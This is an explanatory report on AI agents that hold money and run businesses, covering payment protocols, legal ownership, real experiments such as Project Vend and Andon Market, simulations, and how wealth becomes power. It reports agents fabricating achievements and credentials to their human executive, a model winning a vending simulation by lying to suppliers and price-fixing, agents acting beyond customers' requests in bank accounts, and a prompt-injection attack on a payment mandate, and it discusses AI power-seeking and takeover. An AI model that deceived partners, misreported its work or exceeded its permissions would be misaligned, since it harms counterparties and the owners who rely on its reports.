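# AI Systems That Control Money and Run Businesses: Effects on Power and the Distribution of Wealth

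## What does it mean for an AI system to control money or run a business?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step direction from a human. Most current agents run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Payment companies now let business owners connect agents to their accounts, and some firms have let agents run small shops. Laws proposed in Delaware and Argentina in 2026 would let agents manage companies with no human manager. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about who would hold economic and political power if such arrangements became common.

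Part of the disagreement comes from loose language. "An AI has money" can describe an agent that drafts a payment for a person to approve, or one that holds the only key to a cryptocurrency account. There is no single agreed definition of an "agent" in this field either, and the word covers systems with very different degrees of autonomy, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's record of a discussion on payments law.

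### Agents, principals and firms

In law and economics, an agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. An estate agent, for example, acts for the seller of a house. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to AI, where the principal is whoever deploys the agent, whether a shopper, a firm or an online platform. The paper uses Deep Research, a Google tool that other AI companies soon copied, to illustrate how agents differ from ordinary software. A scholar who uses a search engine gets a list of papers and does the thinking herself. Deep Research takes a question in plain language and chooses the steps needed to answer it, searching the web repeatedly, evaluating the results and writing a report.

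Agents' freedom to decide how to pursue a goal makes them useful but also hard to predict. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the goals that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every situation in advance. An instruction like "go make $1 million" leaves most decisions open, and with current training methods, even developers are unsure what a given agent is optimising for. Researchers call this the alignment problem.

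A firm is an organisation that produces goods or services for sale under common direction. Shahidi and colleagues follow the economist Ronald Coase, who explained why firms exist in terms of transaction costs, the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. When those costs are high, employing people can be cheaper than negotiating a new contract for every task. Firms also depend on law. Most are companies, and a company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

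Suppose Nora owns all the shares in a company that sells desk lamps online. The company has $50,000 in its account and no employees, and it uses an AI agent to order stock, set prices and answer customers. The $50,000 belongs to the company, but Nora has the right to the company's profits. She also has limited liability, which means that she would normally lose no more than she invested if the company cannot pay its debts. If a faulty lamp starts a fire and a court orders the company to pay $200,000 in damages, Nora may lose the whole company, but normally not her house.

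### Four things that "an AI has money" can mean

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), divides a payment into intent, authorisation and settlement. Someone forms a goal that requires a payment, someone with authority approves the payment, and the money is then transferred irreversibly. Nora's agent could take over a small or large part of this sequence.

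An AI agent might only recommend payments. It detects that stock is low and proposes an $8,000 order, and the payment goes through only if Nora, the company's owner, approves it. Her bank can also refuse the payment. The profit goes to the company, and so to her.

An AI agent might make payments within limits. Nora lets hers spend up to $2,000 at a time with suppliers on an approved list. Nobody reviews these payments before they go out, but she must approve larger ones. Stripe, a payments company, has begun to sell a similar arrangement. According to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*, agents can settle invoices, move funds between accounts and convert currencies, while the business decides which accounts an agent can use, whether it can make changes or only view information, and when a human must approve a transfer. Nora still keeps the profit, and she can tighten the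 limits or cancel the agent's access. The bank or payment company can also block a transfer.

That last detail fits poorly with payment law, because Nora authorised a set of rules and not this particular order. Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026) reports that, according to the IMF authors, current systems require a payment order to be traceable to a clearly authorised instruction from the account holder. Munday (2026) states in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that whoever deploys an agent keeps legal responsibility for what it does.

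Nora's position changes if only the agent can make payments. Suppose the company's $50,000 is now in bitcoin in a self-custody wallet, a cryptocurrency account that involves no bank and is controlled by whoever holds its secret key. If only the agent has the key, Nora can neither approve nor block a payment. She still has her legal right to the profit through the company, but she receives it only if the agent sends it. UNIDROIT (2023), an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for private law, separates control of a digital asset from the legal right to it in its *Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law*. It defines control as being able, in fact, to obtain substantially all of the asset's benefit, to keep others from doing so, and to pass these abilities on.

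Sole control is probably rarer than talk of "agents with wallets" suggests. Agents run on somebody's servers, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that the operator can still shut them down. A wallet automates payments but doesn't make the agent independent. An operator who can read the server's memory may also be able to copy the key, in which case the agent never had sole control. Switching off the server prevents further payments but doesn't bring any money back, and if no copy of the key survives, nobody can access the $50,000. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes standard wallets as a poor fit for autonomous agents because whoever has the key has unilateral control. It recommends spending caps, lists of approved counterparties and a way to revoke access, all enforced close to the wallet.

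Finally, the agent might legally own the $50,000. The law would then have to treat the AI system as a legal person, which Hadfield and Koh discuss as one possible way to hold agents accountable. They add that agents would need assets in their own name and under their own control that a court could seize to pay damages. The profit would belong to the agent, and Nora could claim only what the agent owed her. A court could still freeze the money. The agent might also own the money without having the power to spend it, since a child can own a trust fund that a trustee manages, and a legislature could put an AI system in the same position.

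*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. The A-corp would hold property in its own name. If Nora's shop became an A-corp, the corporation would own the shop's money, but the profits would still be hers.

Most published scales of autonomy miss these differences because they track how often a person gets involved. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent-run commerce, ranks financial agents from advisory through supervised and delegated to fully autonomous, where humans set only goals and constraints. Nora could run her shop at the top of that scale and still be able to cancel the agent's access at any time. The scales also lead to contradictory claims about current agents. *SoK* cites OpenClaw, an open-source framework, as a way to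 deploy fully autonomous agents with wallets, while *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two papers probably differ more over what "fully" requires than over what existing agents do.

### Why cash differs from a factory or a patent

The kind of asset an agent controls also matters. A liquid asset is cash, or something its holder can quickly turn into cash with little loss of value. Haubrich and dos Santos (1997), in the Cleveland Fed's *Economic Commentary*, describe liquidity as a trade-off between speed and price. The owner of a US Treasury bill, a form of short-term government debt, can sell it at full price within a day. The owner of a Manhattan office building could also find a buyer in a day, but would probably get a higher price by waiting.

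An agent can use cash more freely than a workshop or a patent. If Nora's company had put its $50,000 into a small workshop, an agent in charge of it could decide which lamps to make, but it would still need electricity, materials and somebody to repair the machines, and each supplier or worker could refuse. Nora or a court could also find the workshop, because it stays in one place. A patent is easier to move, but it is only a right to stop others from using an invention, so it earns little unless courts will enforce it, and finding a buyer may take months. With $50,000 in cash, an agent can buy lamps today and rent computers tomorrow. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent needs money whatever its goal, and that it also needs computing power, without which it cannot run.

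The same flexibility makes cash risky to entrust to anyone. Myers and Rajan (1998), in *The Paradox of Liquidity*, argue that the more liquid a firm's assets are, the less able the firm is to commit to a particular course of action. Haubrich and dos Santos note that managers would find it far easier to run off to Tahiti with Treasury bills than with a marble quarry. Both works are about human managers, but the argument depends on the asset and not on who manages it, so it seems to apply to AI agents too.

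Liquidity also helps creditors, who can value and sell liquid assets more easily after seizing them. A bank deposit is liquid, but the bank controls the agent's access to it, and some banks have begun to use that control. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, which draws on Axios reporting, lists JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley among the institutions taking steps against AI agents that appeared to do more in customers' accounts than the customers had requested. The reports did not establish any financial losses.

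### From a company with software to a company without people

An autonomous firm is a business in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, regardless of who owns it. Firms can be autonomous to different degrees. At the low end is an ordinary company whose accounting program pays the rent on the first of each month. People run the company, and the program follows a fixed rule.

Some one-person companies use agents where they would once have hired staff. The Paypers describes Kubrio, a platform on which children make films, games and comics. Its founder, Vlad Stan, is the only employee. Each morning an agent named Stash reviews the company's balances, subscriptions, failed payments and refunds and sends him a report. Stan plans to let Stash pay contractors, but every payment will still need human approval. A firm can therefore run with almost no people while its agent has very little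 control over money. Stripe reports that solo founders set up 63% of the corporations formed through its Atlas service in the second quarter of 2026, and says that many such businesses rely on agents. The 63% figure does not measure how many of these founders let agents make decisions.

A company can also hand general management to an AI system while humans keep the shares. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes a plan by the start-up Skyfall AI to buy a company and give an AI real authority to double its revenue. An AI chief executive of a Delaware corporation would still have people above it, because Delaware law requires directors to be human, as Arbel and colleagues note. A company with no human manager at any level would need a different legal form.

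The most extreme case is a firm with no human owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and collects payment, all without a manager. If the record of who owns it disappeared, the software would keep running, though its owner would be unknown rather than nonexistent. Fagan accepts that every corporation today still relies on managers' discretion because circumstances change unpredictably, but he expects full automation to become workable for some narrow services. People could still benefit from an AI that has no owner on paper. Fagan cites a warning by the economist Tyler Cowen that people could program an AI to serve them, renounce ownership of it and enjoy its services tax-free.

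### Two questions about power

Would AI systems that control money and run firms shift power from some people to others? Would they shift power from people to themselves? Answering one of these questions does not settle the other, though writers on the subject often treat them as one.

Power between people depends largely on who receives the profits and who loses an income. Suppose Nora replaced her twelve employees with an AI agent that she can overrule at any moment. Her company would keep the money it used to pay in wages, and a country full of such firms would have richer owners and weaker workers. The AI systems would have gained no power, since they would still do what the owners told them.

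The balance of power between people and AI systems depends on whether anyone can in practice stop an agent, redirect it or take the money back. Suppose a thousand shops of equal size each had a different owner and an agent that alone could spend the shop's funds. Wealth would be spread as evenly as before on paper, but no human would be deciding how to use it.

Real cases will often be less clear, because a person can keep the right to intervene but stop exercising it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ranks agents by the role left to the user, warns that users who approve only an agent's most important actions may lose interest, and that their approvals may become meaningless. An owner may also hesitate to switch off an agent if the business would collapse without it. In both cases, some control has moved to the AI system although the legal position has not changed.

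Because the questions differ, a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. For example, a rule that every agent must obey its owner immediately would help keep power from passing to AI systems, but it wouldn't help Nora's twelve former employees.

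## Can AI systems hold money and run a business at a profit today?

AI agents can already hold and spend money, in several ways that give their owners different amounts of control. There is much less evidence that they can earn it. Since 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the start-up Andon Labs and the journalist Evan Ratliff have put agents in charge of small, real businesses. The agents found suppliers, hired staff and built an app. But only a handful of office vending machines seem to have made money, and people did much of the work of running them.

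### How an agent pays

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with a card that belongs to its owner. Suppose Nora, who owns the online lamp company, wants her agent to buy 200 lamps from a wholesaler. She gets a separate company card, sets a monthly limit with the bank and gives the agent the card number. The agent enters the number at the wholesaler's checkout, and the wholesaler's payment provider sends the charge to Nora's bank, which approves or declines it according to the limit. Andon Labs did something similar for its shop in San Francisco. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, the founders put $100,000 in an account and gave the shop's agent a debit card.

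A card number shows that an account can pay, but not that the owner wanted a particular purchase. Several companies have written agent payment protocols, shared technical rules for making and checking payments by AI agents. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Nora would sign a digital record of what the agent may buy, called a mandate, and the wholesaler could check her authorisation before shipping. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, in April 2026, according to the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026). The major card networks have launched their own frameworks, and OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol that lets people buy from a shop without leaving a conversation with an AI assistant.

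A valid signature does not guarantee that the agent buys what its owner wants. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that changes the agent's decisions when the agent reads it. If Nora has signed a mandate for up to $2,000 of stock, a hidden instruction on a supplier's website could lead the agent to spend the full $2,000 on worthless lamps under her valid signature.

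An agent can also pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. The most widely used protocol for this is x402, which Coinbase and Cloudflare developed and the Linux Foundation now maintains. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a message that web engineers reserved in 1997 for when people could pay for online content as easily as they load a page. Visa, in a summary of research it funded, says this never happened because fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic. Newer blockchains can settle a payment for a fraction of a cent.

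*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, describes how an x402 payment works. The agent asks a server for something, such as a page of data. The server replies with the 402 message and a price. The agent repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator then checks the authorisation, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network's fee. No human reviews the payment. By value, 99.6% of x402 payments are made in USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one US dollar.

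An agent that uses x402 can still be under its owner's control, because the owner can keep a copy of the wallet's key. If only the agent has the key, the wallet is hard for anyone to freeze.

The card and cryptocurrency routes are also starting to merge. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026, and it can now settle payments either on a blockchain or in ordinary currency. Visa expects agents to use cards when they shop for people and dollar tokens when one program pays another a few cents. Visa contributed to MPP, so it has a stake in both.

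### How much agents spend

Published figures for agent payments vary widely, even for the same period. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three estimates for one 30-day period. Bloomberg reported $24 million, using data from x402's own website. Blockchain records showed about $3 million. An analyst at the data firm Artemis then removed wash trades, in which someone moves money between their own accounts to make a service look busy, and $1.6 million remained. Levine works for a cryptocurrency investor that would gain from growth in this market, which makes his low figure more credible. OpenZeppelin still cited the $24 million figure in July 2026.

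Wash trading also makes it hard to tell whether use is growing. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions between November 2025 and early February 2026 as artificial, and 90% on the worst day. Daily transactions fell from about 731,000 to 57,000 over roughly the same months, according to Artemis data published by BeInCrypto.

Even a genuine purchase may not come from an agent. A programmer can write a script that buys the same weather data through x402 every hour, and the blockchain record looks just like an agent's. Hodge tried to separate the two. He started with all the x402 payments he could identify since May 2025, about $52.7 million, and removed payments from an address to itself, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million of likely commerce.

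Hodge then applied a loose test and a strict test for agents. The loose test counted buyers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, since an agent that explores different services should pay different prices. Those buyers accounted for 7.5% of the likely commerce, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the buyer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid several sellers. Buyers who passed it accounted for 0.6%, or roughly $150,000 over sixteen months. Hodge accepts that his method may miss agents that buy one service repeatedly at a fixed price. But the undercount would have to be very large for agents to make up most of the trade.

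Most of the purchases are small and technical. Levine lists web scraping at one cent per query, browser sessions, image generation, and sales leads that companies' agents buy for pennies. After removing wash trades and tests, Visa counts 109.6 million x402 transactions up to 21 April 2026, totaling $15.0 million, or about 14 cents each. MPP handled only $25,000 in its first few weeks.

These totals exclude card payments. If an agent orders $500 of candles with a company debit card, the purchase isn't recorded on a blockchain. Of the four protocols Hodge discusses, only x402 has its full volume publicly visible on a blockchain. The low figures are good evidence that agents do little business with one another through x402, but they provide little information about how much agents spend on behalf of shops and shoppers.

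### Project Vend

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs began Project Vend in 2025 to see whether an AI could run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted about a month, according to Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism. The shopkeeper was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that staff called Claudius. Under the instructions excerpted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to generate profits by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

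Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic credited it with quickly finding suppliers of unusual products, but concluded that it made too many mistakes to be worth hiring.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It could now always see what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. It could also collect payment before placing an order. When a customer asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective changes, although it meant higher prices and longer waits.

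Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses. In one message, Seymour set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, reported revenue of $2,649.20 so far and miscalculated the difference by about $64.

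By the end, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. This is the best result from any of the real businesses, but it is hard to know how much profit remained after all the costs, because Anthropic does not say whether the combined profits it charts for the machines account for Claude's computing costs or the wages of the people who helped. Claudius had no way to make payments, so a human had to check every purchase. People also delivered the goods, stocked the fridges and got the agents out of trouble with customers.

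That trouble could be serious. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large onion order months ahead, both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-up in their newsroom, where they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

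Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's other agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular intervention from its staff. The agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of earning money.

### A shop and a café

Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026, is a larger test. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and told an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, to turn $100,000 into a profitable business. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Luna also handles banking, bookkeeping, prices, staff schedules and the security cameras. In November 2026, Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) described Luna as still running the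 store.

In its second week, the agent predicted a profit within three months, which its creators thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After five months, the agent had a little over $60,000 left. The store's sales had totaled about $20,000, roughly enough to cover what Andon Labs owed Anthropic for the AI but no other expenses.

These figures are the closest that any of the real businesses has come to itemised accounts, but they are incomplete. Five months' rent is $37,500, and the AI bill raises the total to $57,500. If the revenue went back into the account, Luna has spent about $60,000, which leaves only $2,500 for stock and the wages of two or three employees. Andon Labs has presumably paid some of these costs from other funds, so the store's true loss is probably well above $40,000. Entrepreneur magazine puts the loss at $62,000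 after four months. That figure may include costs paid from other funds, or the magazine may have mistaken the remaining balance for the loss.

The poor sales have some obvious causes. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. In April, The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described a shop with no sign, no price tags and far too many candles. When an SFGate reporter tried to buy an Olipop soda, the human clerk had to send him to a telephone to order it from Luna, which replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. He had found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon.

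Luna was also a lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its policies and assess the worker. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

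Accounts differ on how much of the business Luna runs. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consults "the Board" about broken tools and strategic doubts. But Kaia Rivera, an employee who opens the shop each morning, said that she has to "boss the boss", and another clerk said it was almost as if he were running the store himself. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). It has also provided help that a normal business would have to pay for, assisting with permits and intervening several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

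The store is weak evidence about AI managers, since many new shops with human managers also lose money and Andon Labs did not open a second one for comparison. The company also benefits from the attention, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing. Publicity could distort the result in either direction, because it attracts curious visitors who might never have come to an ordinary gift shop but also lets the owner benefit from an amusing failure.

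Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put another agent, Mona, in charge. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, and human baristas make the coffee. By May the café had taken in more than $5,700, according to the Associated Press (2026). Less than $5,000 of its budget of over $21,000 remained, but Daily Sabah adds that much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. The first weeks therefore don't show whether the café can cover its running costs. Mona also made some strange purchases. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that it ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones.

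### What a simulated profit shows

Agents do better in simulations. Andon Labs created Vending-Bench to test whether an AI model can run a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which the agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

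In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on a busy simulated street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 won with an average balance of $11,182, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. That is about 18% of the human estimate, though the comparison is rough because the estimate did not account for two rivals on the street. Luna's AI bill for five months was nearly twice Opus 5's average balance.

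A good score shows that a model can keep track of cash, stock and orders through a very long series of decisions. This is relevant evidence because long-term planning was one of the main weaknesses Andon Labs found in its real agents in 2025. Researchers can also repeat the same simulated year with different models, which they can't do with a real shop in San Francisco.

The simulation result is much weaker evidence that the same model could make money in real trade. A simulated vending machine has no clerks asking for time off and no lease at $7,500 a month. Its customers follow a program, while the employees and reporters who dealt with Claudius kept inventing new ways to trick it. Anthropic says this variety of unexpected situations is one reason it runs a real shop.

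Claude Opus 5 won by lying to suppliers and breaking 11 agreements, including price-fixing deals with its rivals, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). A real supplier who found out could stop selling to the business or sue it. If the simulation does not impose similar consequences, part of the $11,182 is profit that a real shop would later lose. Lying can also be profitable in real trade if nobody discovers it.

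However, the results from Andon Market may understate what the newest models can do. Andon Labs said in a post, which the Telugu newspaper Sakshi reproduced, that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it dismissed the employee. The model that won the simulation is therefore newer than the one that managed the shop for its first months. Vending machines are also a small market, and a capable agent might earn more from a business that needs no premises.

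### A software company staffed by agents

Evan Ratliff founded one such business, HurumoAI, to test what agents could do and documented the results in his podcast *Shell Game*. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that Ratliff shared the role of chief executive with an agent called Kyle, while other agents ran technology, marketing and human resources. Each agent had a persona, an email address, a phone number and a Slack account. Their main job was to create an app.

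Working under a tight structure, they built a prototype within three months. When a user of the app, Sloth Surf, wants to waste time online, an agent browses celebrity gossip or social media instead and emails the user a summary. The app has attracted some users, but by May 2026 the company had made no money and Kyle's pitches to investors had failed.

The agents regularly invented achievements. The head of technology reported that the app's performance on mobile phones had improved by 40%, although nobody had done any development work. Kyle claimed a Stanford degree and an investment of more than $1 million. Ratliff estimated that about a tenth of what the agents told him was made up. The false claims also went into the agents' memories, and the agents later repeated them as facts. A manager who relies on such reports might hire people or sign a lease, counting on money that doesn't exist.

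Ratliff had to check everything, so being the only human executive gave him more work. The agents generally stopped working unless he prompted them, but they could be hard to stop. After he joked about a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates and used up $30 of computing credit before he shut them down.

### Which failures have shrunk

Discounts at Anthropic's vending machines fell by 80%, which suggests that agents are now harder to talk into them. Anthropic does not attribute the improvement to the newer models alone, since it changed the instructions and tools during the same period. Customers had also grown tired of asking for deals, and refunds and store credits replaced some of the discounts. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters, who had only just started asking, still got everything for free.

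Selling below cost is easier to fix, because a program can show the agent what it paid for each item. Choosing a good price takes more judgment. Claudius learned to keep a margin on its snacks, but Luna priced a book so high that few people would buy it, and knowing the wholesale price would not have prevented that mistake.

There is no comparable measurement for invented facts. Ratliff's estimate of a tenth applies to one company, and nobody counted false statements the same way at Andon Market. Luna offered to send an employee an advance on her wages through Venmo, a payment app, although it had no Venmo account. That is a smaller error than an imaginary investment, but the two agents had different jobs, so the difference is not evidence of a trend. Forgetfulness remains a problem, since Luna lost track of its own attendance policy while running on a model released long after the ones Claudius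 used.

Some newer models may be too ruthless, rather than too eager to please as Claudius was. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Inc. that developers increasingly train models to pursue their goals ruthlessly, and he has pointed to tests in which the more ruthless models made larger profits. If the same is true in real businesses, owners who want more profit will have a reason to choose agents that treat suppliers and staff worse.

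### Companies with one person or none

Claims about companies with one employee or none depend heavily on what they count. Petersson describes his company's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", but Andon Market has human staff on Andon Labs' payroll, and the lab's own people handle permits, employment law and dismissals. Project Vend had no shop assistants, but Andon Labs' employees stocked its fridges. HurumoAI came closest to having no staff, with a human founder and an intern, but it had no income.

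Stripe's figure for solo founders doesn't settle the question either, because it counts new companies and doesn't cover their finances after they register. Judging whether a one-person company makes money because of its agents requires knowing its revenue, what it spends on AI and contractors, and how many hours the founder works.

Whether an AI system is running a business at a profit can depend on how many hours the founder works. Suppose Nora's company sells $120,000 of lamps in a year. The lamps cost $70,000, and AI and other software cost $20,000. The company reports a profit of $30,000 and would appear in a list of firms without staff, however many hours Nora works. If she spends 2,000 hours a year checking the AI agent's orders and calming angry customers, she earns $15 an hour and the company has, in effect, one badly paid worker. If she spends 50 hours, the agent is running a profitable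 business.

Better evidence may come from businesses that Andon Labs does not run itself. In September 2026 the company released Pion, an agent that other people can put in charge of their organisations, with access to email, phone, banking and a web browser. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs says it wants to see many more real-world experiments than it could run alone.

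## How does money become economic and political power?

Money gives its holder power because many people will accept it in exchange for many things. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, and money is his first example. He takes the definition from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which describes power as useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition".

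Bales also distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do things, from "power-over", the capacity to make other people do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer may gain power-to by becoming rich, and her patients gain some by becoming healthier. Earning money directly increases power-to, but it takes further argument to show that a rich AI system, or a rich owner of AI systems, would gain power over other people.

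### The argument step by step

The full argument has five steps, and different authors defend different parts of it.

1. Money is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith argues this about resources in general. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue it about AI agents.
2. Whoever holds liquid money can redirect it quickly, without the consent of staff or business partners. Myers and Rajan's work on liquidity supports this step.
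3. Money buys labour, computing power, other assets and people's attention. The writer Rudolf Laine argues that AI will make it buy far more labour than it does now.
4. Some of these purchases bring influence over laws and regulations. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that companies run by AI could buy such influence.
5. Influence over the rules helps the buyer keep the money and make more of it. Harari's warning depends on this step too.

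Bales examines how AI systems might use wealth to gain control over people, but he is sceptical that they will. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

Liquidity matters in politics as well as in trade. If Nora asked her employees to help her fight a new safety law, some might refuse or quit. But if she had cash, she or her agent could hire a lobbyist the same afternoon.

An agent that finds money useful may still refuse some ways of getting it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will disempower humanity has to show that these systems would be willing to do so to gain power, and Thorstad finds no good argument that they would.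 He also notes that language models understand moral limits fairly well. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused.

However, a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will handle a budget. The version of Claude that won Andon Labs' vending simulation lied to suppliers and broke agreements to make more money. This is much less serious than disempowering humanity, but it suggests that moral understanding doesn't reliably restrain an agent with a profit target.

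Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that the claim may have little predictive value. It is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options would give it the most power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which no agent running a shop has today. Whether agents seek power by default also matters less for power between people, because an owner who wants more money can tell an agent to earn it.

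### Why AI might make money more powerful

Laine argues that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000. SpaceX started two years later and had less funding for most of its history, but it has far outperformed Blue Origin. A century earlier, the Wright brothers funded their aircraft from their bicycle business and beat the much better-funded Samuel Langley to powered flight.

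Laine blames the difficulty of hiring. It takes talent to recognise talent, so a rich person who knows nothing about rockets will often choose the wrong engineers. Very talented people are also rare, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. A great mathematician may refuse to work on a bank's trading software at any salary.

He then imagines AI that can do almost all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Instead of hiring one brilliant human researcher, anyone who could pay for the computing could run thousands of copies of a brilliant AI researcher, and competition between the copies would push down the price of their work. The AI mathematician would also agree to work on the trading software, unless its safety training ruled that out. An investment fund could launch hundreds of companies without finding hundreds of founders.

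The other half of Laine's argument is that people who have little except their labour would lose bargaining power if AI did the work, because employers and governments would no longer need them. Employers now pay them to get work done, and governments have reasons to educate them and to listen when they strike because the economy and the army depend on them. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could replace their lost wages but not their bargaining power. Laine also expects fewer newcomers to overtake the rich by starting companies or making discoveries. By "capital" he means factories and data centres as well as money, and he worries about the position of humanity as a whole as well as the gap between rich and poor.

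As a hypothetical example, if skilled work costs $100 an hour, $10 million buys 100,000 hours, or the work of 50 people for a year at 2,000 hours each. If AI could do equivalent work for $5 an hour, the same $10 million would buy 2 million hours, or the work of 1,000 people for a year.

The owner of the $10 million could once buy 50 times as much work as a skilled worker could do herself in a year, and can now buy 1,000 times as much. Cheap AI also helps a worker with $1,000 in savings, which now buys 200 hours of work instead of 10, but that is still only a tenth of a working year. Ratios among the rich stay the same, since someone with $10 million can still buy ten times as much work as someone with $1 million. The fall in price mainly widens the gap between people who live on capital and people who live on wages.

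The $5 price leaves out supervision, which took up much of Evan Ratliff's time at HurumoAI. Suppose every 20 hours of AI work require one hour of checking by a person paid $100 an hour. Those 20 hours then cost $200, or $10 an hour, and the $10 million buys only 1 million hours. The checker must also be able to recognise bad work, which is the same problem that makes hiring hard. Laine accepts that buyers may struggle to judge AI talent, but he expects the ability to copy that talent to matter more.

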